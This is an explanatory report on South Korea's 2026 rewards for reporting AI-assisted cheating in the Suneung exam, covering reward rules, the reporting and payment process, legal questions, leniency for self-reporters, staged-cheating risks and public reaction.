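The Commission's formula covers people caught "through" a report, which leaves unclear whether cheaters the informant did not name count. An informant might report one candidate whose phone then leads the police to six others. There is a good case for counting all seven and paying 500 million won, because without the tip the police might have found none of them. But the committee could instead count only the candidate the informant knew about and pay 100 million won, because the police found the others through their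 own work. The question is likely to come up if tips lead to groups, because investigators normally look for accomplices once they have a suspect.

Lee and the Commission both promised the full reward to a cheater who confesses and reports others. Neither said whether the confession counts towards the number of cheaters reported. A candidate who confesses and names two accomplices would get 300 million won if it counts and 200 million if not. Lee said the reward would be paid "as it is", which suggests the candidate would be treated like any other informant, and an outsider who reported all three would get 300 million. But counting the confession would mean paying the candidate 100 million won for admitting their own offence. Excluding the confession seems more sensible, and it fits Lee's description of a reward for reporting other people.

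On 21 November, Lee said that the reward would "in principle" increase for each cheater. In the Korean sentence, the phrase comes after the minimum, so it allows exceptions to the increase but not to the 100 million won. The Commission's cap can count as one such exception, in which case its terms do not contradict the president's. The phrase would also allow the committee to leave out people who played a trivial part or whom proctors had already caught. It is too vague for an informant to predict which names will count.

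**Minor offences.** The order of 17 November covered only cheating with advanced equipment. Lee's correction and the Commission's final terms referred to cheating in the Suneung generally, which includes keeping an unused phone in a pocket or writing after the time is up. Taken literally, the terms would give someone who reported either at least 100 million won. The government probably doesn't want this, since the scheme was a response to smart glasses and hidden cameras. But the minimum prevents the committee from paying a smaller reward for a minor offence, so it would have to pay at least 100 million won or find a reason to pay nothing.

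According to *수능 부정행위 신고하면 포상금 '최대 5억'…'최소 1억'* (김, 2026), the Commission opened a two-month reporting period on 20 November, three days before it announced the final terms. On the first day, the official offer was still "up to" 100 million won. The Commission did not explicitly extend the new terms to people who reported that day, though it would be strange to pay them less than someone who waited until the Tuesday, especially after Lee had insisted that the ceiling was wrong.

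## How a tip becomes a payment

The Commission pays the reward only after other officials have established that someone cheated and have acted against that person. In a hypothetical case, a student remembers on 1 December a chat in which a former classmate described reading answers off his smart glasses during the Suneung. She still has the messages and wants the reward.

### Filing the report

She can report him through the Clean Portal, the Commission's whistleblowing website, or deliver the report in person or by post, 이선민 wrote for Insight. A week or so earlier, she could have reported him to the Education Ministry, which ran a cheating report centre on its website. On 23 November, 신진용, who heads the ministry's university admissions policy division, still planned to keep that centre open indefinitely, according to 이대희 of the news site Pressian. By 27 November, the government had made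 the Commission the only channel for reports, 채 reported.

People who had already written to the ministry should still qualify for the reward, since the 18 November offer covered tips sent to the ministry's report centre. The Public Interest Whistleblower Protection Act also covers reports to the authority responsible for the matter, not just to the Commission. But the Commission has not confirmed that it will pay for these tips, so it would be safer to file them again.

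The Commission calls 20 November 2026 to 19 January 2027 an intensive reporting period. The student could still report her classmate in February, because the act lets people report violations at any time. However, the Commission has not said whether its minimum of 100 million won will apply to later tips, and cheats will have less to fear from 20 January if it doesn't.

The offer may also extend beyond the Suneung. On 24 November 이데일리 reported that a centre at the Commission takes reports of cheating in state exams generally, with rewards of up to 500 million won. The minimum comes from announcements that cover only the Suneung.

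Under Article 8 of the act, the student has to sign her report and give her name and contact details. She must also identify the classmate, describe what he did and attach her evidence. The original messages on her phone would be more useful than screenshots, which are easy to fake. Officials can ask her for more information, and may drop the case if she repeatedly fails to supply it.

Her claim could fail at this stage. Under the act's original text of 2011, an allegation does not count as a public interest report if the informant knew or could have known it was false, so a careless accusation might not count. Nor does a report count if the informant uses it to demand money, so a friend who first tried to blackmail the classmate might not qualify. Wanting the state's reward is presumably fine, since the act itself offers it.

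Agencies may also drop a report that only repeats what is already public. Someone who sends a link to a forum post boasting about cheating will probably earn nothing without further evidence, such as the poster's identity.

### The investigation

The Commission passes the report to the Education Ministry, which establishes whether the classmate cheated. Since October 2021, tips that the Commission forwards without a formal referral have had the same standing as formally referred ones, according to an official summary of the act's amendments. This should help informants whose tips are too vague for the Commission to judge.

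The ministry can look at the classmate's answers and question his proctors, but only the police can search his home for the glasses, and they need a warrant. The messages alone may not be enough proof, since he could say he was joking, and people sometimes invent such stories to impress friends. A purchase record would help, as would the AI company's logs if it still has them.

If the ministry files a criminal complaint, the police investigate and prosecutors decide whether to charge him. The student doesn't have to prove the case, but she may have to answer questions about how she got the messages and whether she left anything out.

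No official has announced a deadline for any of this. Korea's main anti-corruption law, which the Commission also administers, gives it 60 days to deal with a report and the investigating agency another 60, with extensions. If exam tips take as long, the ministry would finish handling the student's report around the end of March. Korean universities start classes at the beginning of that month, so the classmate might already be attending one by then.

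### The disposition

If the ministry concludes that the accused test-taker cheated, it can void his score and ban him from retaking the exam. If it drops the case for lack of evidence, the student who reported him gets nothing, even if she was right.

The Commission has to confirm the investigators' result and any "administrative/judicial action" before it pays, according to 김나리. The Korean text joins the two adjectives with a dot that can mean "and" or "or". The student might be paid within months if a voided score is enough, but she could wait for years if she also needs a criminal verdict and the classmate appeals. The Commission's terms of 19 November mentioned only an administrative disposition, so "or" is the more likely meaning.

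The classmate could also challenge the voided score in court. The Commission has not said whether it would wait for the ruling before paying. It would have good reason to, since it might otherwise have to recover 100 million won from the student who sent the tip. The act includes an article on recovering payments.

### The committee's decision

The Commission's compensation deliberation committee then votes on whether to pay and how much. It must decide whether the student's report exposed the cheating, but it does not have to investigate the cheating again. If the police had already found the classmate's name in a seller's order book, the committee could conclude that the student's report had changed nothing and refuse to pay.

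She is also in a weaker position than many of the Commission's other informants, because Korean law distinguishes a reward (*posanggeum*) from compensation (*bosanggeum*). According to *Republic of Korea whistle blower reward programme*, a summary by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, insiders can get compensation when their information directly leads to the recovery of public money, and the Commission can pay a reward when a report serves the public interest without recovering any.

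*Anti-Corruption 2026* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the same distinction in the anti-corruption law. An informant can request compensation, but the Commission "may" provide a reward. Whether the student is paid therefore depends on the committee's discretion, although the Commission has publicly committed to paying.

Compensation can also be much larger. UNODC gives a limit of 3 billion won, but Mondaq's *South Korea's 75-Year-Old Tax Whistleblower Program Just Got Stronger* suggests that parliament abolished the limit in August 2024. The student would not receive compensation, because the report brings in no money.

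The Commission has not said how soon after the vote it will pay. The tax service pays informants within two months after the related litigation ends or the time for appeals runs out, according to Mondaq. A similar deadline would be reasonable for exam tips.

### Whether the act covers exam cheating

The committee can use this scheme only if cheating in the Suneung is a violation under the act, which is not obvious. The 2011 text covered acts that harm public health and safety, the environment, consumers or fair competition. Lawmakers presumably meant "fair competition" to refer to businesses, not exam candidates. Parliament later added comparable public interests, a category that could more easily cover exam cheating.

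The act must also be punishable, or subject to certain administrative measures, under one of the laws on an official list. The list had 180 laws in 2011, according to the preface to the Commission's 2023 commentary, and 497 by November 2025, according to *Whistleblower Protection Practice in the Republic of Korea* (2025), a presentation for the International Association of Anti-Corruption Authorities (IAACA). The relevant law here is the Higher Education Act, under which the ministry voids cheats' scores and bans them from the exam. It has been on the list since 20 April 2021.

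Prosecutors can charge exam cheats with obstruction of business, but that offence is in the Criminal Act, which is not on the list. The case for including exam cheating therefore depends on the administrative penalties. The 2011 text gives the revocation or suspension of permits as examples, and a ban from an exam is at least similar to a suspension.

On 23 November the Commission's chair, Jeong Il-yeon, called the cheating a "public interest violation", the term used in the act. After that, the committee could hardly turn an informant away by arguing that exam cheating isn't one.

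### Whether the rules had to change

In the end the Commission used its existing reward scheme, apparently without any change to the act or its decree.

It could do this because the government had raised the maximum reward for a public interest report from 200 million to 500 million won in December 2023, a change described in The Asia Business Daily's *Public Interest Whistleblower Rewards Increased to Up to 500 Million KRW*. If the tax accountant had confessed three years earlier, the Commission would have needed a change to the decree before it could offer more than 200 million won.

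The higher limit applies only to reports made after that reform, but the cheating itself can have happened earlier. Someone who now reports cheating in the 2022 exam could in principle receive up to 500 million won.

The Commission could also extend its minimum of 100 million won to earlier reports without amending anything. A tip from exam day ought to qualify, since the government wanted the reward to start with that exam. Someone who reported Suneung cheating in October, before anyone had offered a reward, would have a much weaker claim.

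### A phone left in a bag

Read literally, the Commission's announcement covers even a phone that a candidate forgot in a bag, but anyone who reports one is very unlikely to get 100 million won.

One difficulty is that a tip may be hard to prove. The ministry doesn't need an informant if a proctor finds the phone, but if nobody finds it, there may be little evidence weeks later that it was in the bag.

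The legal basis is also weaker for reports that a candidate had a banned device but didn't use it. In earlier years, such a candidate lost that year's score but could sit the exam again the next year. Candidates who used a device were also banned. If exam cheating falls under the act because a ban resembles a suspension, a violation that brings no ban may not be covered.

Officials also treat possessing a smart device differently from using one. The ministry recorded 112 violations involving smart devices in the 2026 exam but filed criminal complaints only over the six in which a candidate had used one, according to 채. At the briefing on 23 November, a reporter asked whether cheats would lose places they had won through early admission. 신진용 answered that it depended on whether they had used the device, and urged caution in cases of mere possession. He was talking about admissions, not the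 reward, but it would be strange to pay 100 million won for a report of possession when the candidate might not even lose a university place over it.

An informant can therefore be fairly confident of the reward only if the device was in use. The Commission could remove the doubt by publishing which violations qualify for the reward.

### Tips about past exams

The ministry also accepts tips about Suneungs from any earlier year. These tips are hard to investigate, partly because the ministry has kept test papers for only one year. It now plans to keep them for five years so that it can examine suspicious cases later.

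Test papers can be useful evidence because candidates write their working on them. A perfect mathematics score on a paper with no working would be suspicious. But the change does little for tips about exams before November 2025, because those papers should already be gone. Even the 2025 papers were nearing the end of their one-year retention period just as the Commission started taking reports.

For example, an anonymous writer claimed to have entered medical school by cheating in the Suneung for the 2024 academic year. A friend who knows the writer's identity could report the writer now, but without the test paper, investigators would need other evidence, such as old messages, a receipt for the device or a confession to the police.

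Prosecutors also generally have only seven years to bring charges for an offence with a maximum sentence of five years, such as obstruction of business. They can therefore no longer charge most cheating in Suneungs before November 2019. For a reward in those cases, an informant would depend on the ministry voiding a score from years ago, when the cheat may already have graduated. Asked what would happen to past admissions, 신진용 said only that the ministry would consider the matter from several angles.

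### Several informants, anonymous tips and officials

Suppose another friend reports the same classmate. The decree under the anti-corruption law treats several reports of the same act as one for compensation, and the informants share the money according to what each contributed. The Commission has not announced a rule for exam tips, but it would be natural to do the same. The student with the messages could then expect more than a friend who only passed on a rumour. The law also bars overlapping payments, which should stop someone from collecting twice for one report under different schemes.

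If the student wants to hide her name even from investigators, she can have a lawyer report for her. The act calls this a "non-real name report by proxy" (Anti-Corruption & Civil Rights Commission, 2024). The lawyer files the report under the lawyer's own name, and the Commission keeps the student's details under seal. A completely anonymous tip might still get the classmate caught, but the Commission would not know whom to pay.

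Eligibility is less clear for officials, who have a duty to report violations they learn of through their work. Paying them extra for it would be odd. In 2023, the government proposed amending the decree to deny compensation to current and former officials who report matters they had investigated. The proposal concerned compensation, not rewards, but the same reasoning would exclude a police officer who finds evidence of a second cheat while searching the first one's phone.

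Proctors fall somewhere in between. Most are teachers, and their job is to watch for cheating, so the committee would have good grounds to refuse a reward to one who catches a candidate in the exam room. A teacher who overhears a pupil in December boasting about having cheated has a better claim.

### The budget

채 reports that the Commission will pay the reward through its scheme for public interest reports, which suggests that the money will come from its ordinary reward budget. The government has not announced separate funds for the exam.

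The exam rewards are large by the Commission's standards. In the second quarter of 2025, it paid 44 informants about 650 million won, according to Financial News' *How much can you get for public interest reporting?* (2025), an average of about 15 million won each. Seven exam rewards at the minimum rate would exceed that quarter's total.

Most of the cost will probably fall in 2027, since few cases will be finished before then. This gives the government some time to secure the money, either in next year's budget or through the special fund it has been planning for large rewards. If the money isn't there, the committee may find reasons to refuse doubtful claims.

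### Protection for informants

The Commission acknowledges in the preface to its commentary that some Koreans still see whistleblowers as traitors, whatever their reports achieve. The student might well worry more about being seen that way than about the paperwork.

The main safeguard for informants is keeping their identity secret. Anyone who reveals it faces up to five years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won, according to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Corruption 2025*. Officials can also leave informants' names out of investigation and court records. Informants, their relatives and people who live with them can ask for personal protection if there is clear evidence that the informant has suffered serious harm or is at significant risk of it.

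The rules against retaliation mainly protect employees. If a cram school dismisses a tutor within two years of the tutor's report, the law presumes that the report was the reason. According to the commentary, Korean courts have made this presumption hard to rebut. The school would have to prove that it had a clear reason to dismiss the tutor even if none of the events connected with the report had happened. The Commission can also order the school to reverse the dismissal.

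If the classmate sues the student for damages, the Commission can submit its opinion to the court, a power it has had since July 2021. Since October 2021, informants have also been able to get support for all legal costs arising from their reports, according to Moon in *Expansion of Public Interest Report Compensation... Support for All Litigation Costs*.

Protecting her from her friends is harder. The act's definition of retaliation includes ostracism and assault as well as dismissal, but the Commission cannot restore her friendships by order. If the classmate sent those messages only to her, he will know who reported him as soon as investigators ask him about them.

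## Cheaters who report accomplices, and the risk of staged cheating

Lee also wanted cheaters to report one another. He offered a lighter punishment and the same reward as any other informant to cheaters who confess and name others who took part.

### The offer to self-reporters

The terms became slightly less generous within a week. On 17 November Lee ordered a system that would reduce or waive "punishments and sanctions" for people who report cheating they took part in, according to the post that 손 quotes. On 21 November he promised self-reporters the full reward, but only a reduced punishment. The Commission used the same terms two days later, 이 reported for Yonhap. Neither statement mentioned a waiver, or sanctions, which would naturally include the ban from the exam. This may just be loose wording, but it gave cheats less assurance that they could escape punishment altogether.

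Existing law allows more leniency than the later promises did. Under Article 14 of the Public Interest Whistleblower Protection Act, a court may reduce or waive an informant's sentence for an offence discovered through the report. The Commission can also ask an authority to reduce or waive an administrative sanction, and the authority must agree unless it has a good reason not to. A cheater who self-reports could therefore still escape punishment, although nobody has promised this.

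The Commission can't guarantee leniency, because prosecutors decide on charges, courts on sentences and the Education Ministry on bans. The ministry also seems very unlikely to let a confessed cheater keep their score.

It is also unclear how early a cheater has to confess. Neither Lee nor the Commission has set a deadline, so a cheater whose partner is already talking to the police may be too late. The Criminal Act separately allows a lighter sentence for offenders who turn themselves in to investigators, but admitting an offence under questioning does not count.

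### What a cheater stands to lose

The possible penalties for using a smart device in the exam are:

- The ministry voids the score.
- It bans the cheat from the exam, for one year under the old law and for ten under a bill now in parliament.
- A court can impose up to five years in prison. Police are investigating a 20-year-old repeat candidate, whom proctors found with a camera and Bluetooth earphones, for obstructing official duties by deception, 안준영 wrote for the news site WikiTree. He told them he had prepared the equipment because he was anxious.
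- Universities expel cheats who are already enrolled, according to the government's plan of 18 November. Many Koreans sit the exam again while at university, hoping to move to a better one.

라창현 reported that the ruling party and the government also want a law requiring the expulsion of students later found to have cheated to get in, and limiting their readmission.

The ten-year ban is close to becoming law. A subcommittee approved the bill on 30 November and parliament's Education Committee approved it on 2 December, according to The Korea Herald's *Parliamentary committee passes bill imposing 10-yr ban for cheating* (2026). It still had to pass the Legislation and Judiciary Committee and a vote of the whole parliament. The ruling party's floor leader had promised to get it passed during the current regular session.

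The longer ban is for serious cheating, which includes using a device to photograph or send questions or answers, getting help from AI, sitting the exam for someone else and obtaining the questions in advance (조, 2026, *수능 중대 부정행위 10년 응시 제한⋯교육위 소위 통과*). The ten-year ban starts the year after the exam, so an 18-year-old who cheated in November 2026 could not sit the exam again until November 2037, at about 29.

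A student would get a one-year ban for merely keeping a device, but would only have their score voided for disobeying a proctor. The ban would also strengthen the legal case for rewarding someone who reports a phone in a bag, though the other objections to such a reward would remain.

The bill would apply the ten-year ban to the exam of 19 November, and to earlier exams, such as those of 2024 and 2025, if officials discovered the cheating on or after that date. The subcommittee left the provision on earlier exams for the Legislation and Judiciary Committee to examine.

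The Constitution forbids retroactive criminal punishment, but a ban from an exam is an administrative sanction. The Constitutional Court is still reluctant to accept laws that attach new burdens to past conduct, though it makes exceptions, such as when people could have foreseen the change. Candidates in November 2026 had some warning, since Han had announced the ten-year ban two days before. Candidates in 2024 and 2025 had none, so the part of the bill that covers them is much harder to defend. Lee Hye-sook, a senior Education Ministry official, argued on 18 November that a clear legal basis and a precise definition of the people affected would greatly reduce the constitutional risk. That would help against a charge of vagueness, but it wouldn't make the law any less retroactive.

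### Two cheats who could report each other

Suppose two candidates cheated together and nobody has noticed. All the figures in this example are invented except the reward. Each candidate values the resulting university place at 100 million won and the full punishment at a loss of 200 million. If both keep quiet, officials have a 10 per cent chance of catching them.

A cheater who self-reports loses their university place, gets half the punishment, and receives 100 million won for naming their partner. We assume that if both report, the first gets these terms, the other gets the full punishment, and each is equally likely to be first. The table shows one cheater's average result in millions of won.

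| | Partner keeps quiet | Partner reports |
|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet | +70 | −200 |
| Report | 0 | −100 |

Neither candidate gains by reporting a partner who is certain to keep quiet, but silence is the worst choice if the partner reports. In this example, reporting becomes the better choice once a candidate thinks the other is more than about 41 per cent likely to report. Without the reward, the threshold would be about 77 per cent.

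Waiving the punishment altogether, as Lee's first post allowed, would have a much stronger effect than halving it, which breaks up only pairs who already distrust each other. A self-reporter would end up with 100 million won, more than the 70 million from both staying silent. Each cheater would then do better by reporting, no matter what the other did, so even a trusted friend would have a reason to report.

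The pair would also have to trust each other for a long time, because either could report the other months later. Candidates who met through a seller have less reason to be loyal. A candidate who expects this may decide not to cheat with anyone, but could still cheat alone.

### The comparison with cartels

Competition authorities use the same distrust against companies that secretly fix prices. In South Korea, companies race to report their cartels to the Fair Trade Commission because the first to report can escape the fine entirely. The second normally gets half off, but gets no reduction if the cartel had only two members.

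The exam scheme has no announced rule giving priority to the first cheat who reports. Its literal terms might even let two cheats report each other and each claim 100 million won. The committee would almost certainly treat the two reports as one case, but a published rule would be clearer and would give cheats a reason to report before their accomplices do.

Lee's offer goes further than ordinary cartel leniency by paying the offender. *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (Maria Bigoni, Sven-Olof Fridolfsson, Chloé Le Coq and colleagues, 2012) tested such payments in a laboratory market. Reduced fines led to fewer cartels, but the ones that still formed were more stable. When the first member to report also received a reward, participants reported cartels systematically and could no longer keep prices high. The result supports paying self-reporters, although the participants played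 repeatedly for small stakes and did not have to betray a school friend.

### Cheats who act alone

The offer gives nothing extra to a cheater who has no accomplice to report. Generative AI can do the accomplice's work, so many of the cheaters the government is most worried about probably act alone. In the example, a lone cheater who keeps quiet still gains 70 million won on average. Confessing would mean losing the university place and accepting at least part of the punishment, with no reward.

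Someone who cheated alone might try to report the seller of the device instead of an accomplice. The promises of 21 and 23 November concern people who cheated jointly, and it is unclear whether a seller counts as one of them. There is a stronger case for counting a seller who coached the buyer and supplied answers than one who only mailed the device. If the seller is abroad, Korean officials may also be unable to impose the penalty that the reward depends on.

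At least one foreign seller of cheating help has threatened its own customers. On 16 November a Chinese company boasted on Telegram that the top scorer in the tax accountant exam had used its help, 이데일리 reported. Two days later the company was demanding 5 ether (about 12 million won in cryptocurrency) to keep its records of users' cheating confidential, according to 서울신문's *부정행위 기록 갖고 있다… 1200만원 내라” 세무사 수석 홍보한 中업체 ‘협박범’ 돌변* (2026). *기밀비용, 1200만원 내라” 中 커닝업체 기존고객 ‘협박’ 나서* (김, 2026) also describes the demand as aimed at past customers. Customers can't easily check the company's claims, so it may have invented both its role in the tax exam and the records.

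The reward makes this kind of blackmail more frightening. A buyer now knows that someone could earn at least 100 million won for proof of cheating, more than eight times what the company was asking. Paying doesn't remove the danger, because the company can keep a copy and ask again. But the company would have trouble claiming the reward, because it would have to identify itself to Korean officials and its demand for money would probably disqualify it.

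Going to the police might be the best option for these buyers. The government could encourage them by promising leniency to anyone who confesses and hands over evidence against a seller, but Lee's offer doesn't clearly include that promise.

### Two friends stage a case

Within hours of Lee's first post, someone objected on Orbi, a forum for exam candidates, that two students with no plans for university could work together. One would use a tiny camera in the exam, the other would report it, and they would share the money, 홍연주 wrote for Insight. The idea spread again after the Commission raised the maximum reward to 500 million won, when critics also called the payments to self-reporters a loophole, according to 이데일리.

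Two friends who stage cheating do better if one poses as an outsider instead of using the offer to self-reporters, because then only the other expects to be punished. The Commission would pay 100 million won for one cheater, or 50 million for each friend. Each share is roughly two years' full-time pay at the 2026 minimum wage, which is a lot for a 19-year-old.

| | The friend who cheats | The friend who reports |
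|---|---|---|
| Gain if the plan works | 50 million won, if the other shares it | 50 million won after sharing |
| Voided score and ban | Certain, but may not matter | None |
| Prosecution for cheating | Likely | Only if officials discover the plan |
| Prosecution for fraud | Only if officials discover the plan | Only if officials discover the plan |

A bigger group could earn more, but more people would have to keep the secret. If one person reported five friends, the reward would be 500 million won, or about 83 million for each of the six.

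The friend who cheats takes most of the risk and has to trust the other to share the money. Korean courts don't enforce contracts of this kind, so the informant could keep all 100 million won. The friend who cheated could expose the plan, but would have to admit to a further offence.

The plan could also fail on exam day if a proctor finds the camera before the friend reports it. The report would then expose nothing, and the cheater would face the penalties without a reward. The friends therefore have to get the camera past the searches and then produce convincing evidence of it.

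They had little time to try this in 2026, because registration for the exam had closed long before Lee mentioned a reward. Most of the later jokes were about November 2027, when the current minimum may no longer apply.

### Would the safeguards stop them?

김나리 gives the usual reply to the online jokes, which is that the reward requires a disposition and the committee's approval, and that the penalties leave the cheater with no real profit.

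The requirement for a disposition protects well against invented cases but much less well against staged ones, because the friend with the camera really has cheated and wants to be caught. The ministry could void the score and impose the ban without suspecting that the cheating was staged.

The ban and the voided score may not trouble someone who doesn't want to go to university, and expulsion doesn't affect someone who isn't a student. But the ban lasts ten years, and someone who has no interest in university at 19 may want a nursing degree at 25.

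Any cheater who is prosecuted faces police questioning, probably a phone search, and possibly a criminal record, which can make it harder to get a job. A prison sentence, even a suspended one, also bars the person from the civil service for a time.

Prosecution would not necessarily make staged cheating unprofitable. Courts can impose a fine instead of prison, up to 15 million won for obstruction of business or 10 million won for obstructing official duties by deception. A cheater who paid the larger fine and received half the reward would still be 35 million won ahead. First offenders rarely receive the maximum prison sentence, and a judge who doesn't know the cheating was staged may view the cheater as a foolish candidate who gained no university place.

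The committee is therefore the most important safeguard. It can ask how the informant learned of the cheating and refuse to pay if the answer is unconvincing. It can't reject all reports from friends, since friends are among the people most likely to have honest evidence. Better warning signs than friendship would be a cheater who never applied to a university or an informant with unusually complete evidence. Messages about sharing the reward would be stronger proof, but only the police could search for them.

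Looking for a partner online is particularly risky. By 18 November, police had identified and questioned a man in his twenties who had posted that he would cheat with a tiny device, according to 이데일리's *초소형 장비로 수능 부정행위 하겠다"…게시물 올린 20대 경찰 조사* (2026). A post recruiting people to share the reward would also reveal the motive to investigators.

### False reports and repayment

If the friends only invent the cheating, for example by writing fake messages, the one who reports it risks prosecution for false accusation. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, twice the maximum for cheating. The other friend's agreement is no defence, because the Supreme Court has held that the offence mainly protects the justice system. That friend could also be liable for encouraging or helping with the accusation.

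That offence doesn't apply if one of them really used a camera, because the accusation is true. The friend who reports it could still be guilty of taking part in the cheating, for helping to plan it. Hiding the plan to collect the reward could also be fraud, which carries a higher maximum sentence than the cheating.

The whistleblower act gives the Commission another reason to refuse. It excludes reports made for an improper purpose, even if they are accurate. Someone who arranges an offence in order to report it almost certainly has an improper purpose.

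If the friends have already received the money, the Commission can try to recover it. Article 29 of the act provides for the return of payments obtained by lying or other improper means. Its original text mentioned compensation and relief payments, not rewards. However, general administrative law also allows an agency to cancel a payment decision obtained by deceit. The money would be harder to recover if the friends had spent it.

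The Commission could more easily refuse or recover a reward if it asked every informant to sign a statement that they had not arranged the cheating or agreed to share the reward with the cheater. An honest friend could sign it without difficulty, and so could someone who decided only after the exam to report their own cheating.

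## How candidates, parents, politicians and the press responded

People began criticising the reward online the night Lee announced it, and opposition politicians and newspaper columnists soon joined in. On the morning of 18 November, 홍연주 collected some of the earliest comments for Insight, from an online community for parents and from Sumanhwi and Orbi, two forums for exam candidates. The comments show what worried people, but they aren't a reliable guide to how common those worries were, because anyone can pose as a candidate on a forum and reporters tend to pick the angriest or funniest posts. Nobody seems to have polled Koreans about the reward.

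Much of the anger that night was about Lee's plan, announced in the same post, to send emergency alerts during the exam. One candidate on Sumanhwi wrote that the alarm would lower more grades than AI cheating would. Another asked whether candidates could sue the state if it went off during the English listening test. Neither complaint shows what its writer thought of the reward. One joke did combine the two subjects, asking whether the first person in the room to report a ringing hidden phone would get 100 million won. That person almost certainly would not, because the proctor would hear the phone too.

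### Candidates as monitors

Parents asked whether their children were going to the exam as candidates or proctors. One asked why children who needed to concentrate on the questions had to catch cheats.

Jang Dong-hyuk, leader of the People Power Party, the main conservative opposition, made the same complaint on the morning of the exam. He told a meeting of party leaders that the reward reminded him of North Korea's "five-household system", which he had learned about in middle school. He asked whether candidates busy with their own papers were also supposed to watch for cheating at the next desk, 김민지 reported for the news site iNews24.

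Under that system, which dates from the late 1950s, the North Korean authorities put a trusted party member in charge of about five households. The party member taught them the party's policies, watched how they lived and reported on them.

Jang's comparison is exaggerated. North Korean families could not refuse supervision by someone looking for disloyalty to the state, whereas reporting a Suneung cheat is voluntary and the reward covers only one kind of dishonesty. But both schemes give people a reason to suspect those around them. Someone 김나리 quoted on 27 November made this point without mentioning North Korea, asking whether the government was preventing cheating or treating every citizen as a potential criminal.

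Lee's post of 17 November lists the reward as a follow-up measure, separate from the preparations for exam day, according to the Korean text in an article by Stasiuk (2026), *Gigantyczne nagrody za wykrycie ściągania na egzaminach*. This suggests that Lee was thinking more of people who hear about cheating afterwards, such as a friend a candidate boasts to, than of other candidates in the room. But he didn't exclude tips about what candidates saw during the exam, and people who read "100 million won" two days before it could easily miss the distinction.

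A candidate who considered the odds would probably have kept working anyway. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 cheats with a device. Suppose also that someone who keeps glancing around a room of 25 has a one-in-ten chance of noticing and proving any cheating that the proctors miss. Both figures are invented. On average, watching the others would then earn:

24 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 100 million won = 240,000 won (about $180)

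That is very little compared with the risk of losing marks in an exam that decides where someone goes to university. Proctors may also suspect copying if a candidate keeps looking at other desks. So the parents' complaint is more convincing as a description of the mood the reward could create than as a prediction of candidates' behaviour.

### Fear of false accusation

One Orbi user wrote that, with 100 million won on offer, becoming the target of a witch-hunt was scarier than the checks for cheating.

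This fear is reasonable. Some of the behaviour that gave earlier cheats away, such as touching their glasses or going to the toilet twice, is also common among nervous teenagers. A candidate who does far better than in the mock exams may have had a good day. A jealous classmate might suspect a hidden camera, and the reward now gives them a financial reason to report it.

김다운 reported that officials promised from the start to pay only for confirmed cases, so a false accusation should earn nothing. It can still harm the accused, who may have to spend the university application season answering questions about a phone. Some friends may go on believing the accusation after officials drop the case.

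The threat of prosecution for false accusation deters only people who would knowingly lie. Someone who honestly misreads a classmate's behaviour commits no crime, and such mistakes are probably more common than lies.

The whistleblower act gives the accused some protection against both. Officials who handle a report may not disclose its contents, including the name of the accused, until an investigation has found a violation. A report to the Commission is therefore much less damaging to an innocent candidate than a public accusation. People openly suspected the LEET candidate before the government had offered any reward. If the reward persuades people to take their suspicions to officials instead of posting them online, it could prevent some witch-hunts. Informants can still do both, but the Commission could discourage that by refusing to pay anyone who has publicly named the accused.

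### Two days before the exam

One commenter in the parents' community called the plan completely ineffective and said it was only meant to quieten public opinion. A candidate thought the size of the reward showed that Lee believed only one or two people were cheating. This reasoning has some merit, since paying for 1,000 cheats at the minimum rate would cost 100 billion won (about $75 million).

Jang wrote on Facebook on 18 November that the reward left him dumbfounded and asked whether this was Lee's idea of preventing cheating, 이우중 reported in the Herald Business. Most of the post was about the alerts, but it ended with an attack on what Jang called the "Lee Jae-myung jailbreak law", which was unrelated to exams. Choi Su-jin, a spokesperson for his party, blamed the crisis on the government, which she said had devoted itself to protecting the president from his legal troubles. She wanted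 Lee to dismiss the education minister, Choi Kyo-jin, and come up with measures that worked.

The opposition had an interest in making the government look incompetent, but it had a good argument about the delay. Jang said on exam day that the government had done nothing about a problem people had raised long before. That is too harsh, because officials had already banned smart glasses from the Suneung. Still, proctors had caught someone wearing a pair at another test in May. If the government had announced a reward in September, candidates would have heard about it before many of them bought a device.

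Jang also argued that the government should have postponed the exam, as it did for a week in 2017 after an earthquake in the city of Pohang. He said the 2017 delay had caused no confusion, but universities had to move their own entrance tests and candidates had to keep revising for another week. A postponement would still have helped the reward, because the Commission settled the terms six days after Lee's order, and a week's delay would have left just enough time to publish them before the exam.

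Lee's wish to calm public opinion is harder to judge, but it was probably part of his motive, since he announced the measures directly to the public and asked readers to spread the word. However, he had been calling for enormous rewards since February, for offences as different as price-fixing and subsidy fraud, so he didn't invent the idea to relieve short-term political pressure. The government also increased its offer after the exam. If it had only wanted to reassure people until 19 November, it could have quietly dropped the reward, although the public was still angry about cheating then.

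The late announcement did less damage to detection than to deterrence, since informants had two months after the exam to come forward.

### Paying the public to do the government's job

On 28 November Jeong Seong-hun, who runs the economics desk at the news agency Newspim, objected to the reward in principle. Jeong wrote that the state was offering 500 million won to catch exam cheats, rather than to expose a slush fund or organised crime. The headline called the reward a "price tag" on the government's responsibility, because the state sets and supervises the exam.

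By 18 November the press was quoting the minister, Choi Kyo-jin, as saying that officials couldn't catch AI cheats, which made this criticism easier. The teachers' union in Incheon, a city west of Seoul, told the government not to make proctors responsible for identifying AI cheating and asked for specialist detection equipment, 홍연주 wrote for Insight. *'수능 D-3' 감독 교사들 "AI커닝, 구체적 지침 달라…시험제도 근본적 개선도 필요"* (최, 2026) reports that two national unions had already asked on 16 November for a fundamental reform of the exam and for clearer instructions that went beyond another reminder to be careful and covered devices other than smart glasses.

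Teachers also had reason to dislike informants, because those who supervised the exam could be reported themselves. The youth committee of the ruling Democratic Party had opened an online centre, separate from the reward, that took tips about AI cheating and complaints about lax proctoring. A teachers' union demanded on 18 November that the party close it immediately, 이데일리 reported.

Choi Kyo-jin offered to resign on 22 November, taking responsibility for the confusion. The Korean Federation of Teachers' Associations called the decision late but right, according to 강진아. The more left-wing Korean Teachers and Education Workers Union said the minister had shown the limits of his leadership, 이데일리 reported. Both groups were judging his handling of cheating as a whole, so their statements are not evidence that teachers opposed the reward.

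The government sent thousands of extra staff to supervise the exam as well as offering rewards, which weakens Jeong's objection. The reward money would not have bought much equipment either, since one reward of 500 million won divided among the 1,312 test sites comes to about 380,000 won (less than $300) per site. Even a well-equipped proctor cannot hear what a candidate tells a friend afterwards, so the government would still need tips. Jeong's argument is stronger in the long term, because a government that relies on informants every November has less reason to fix the exam.

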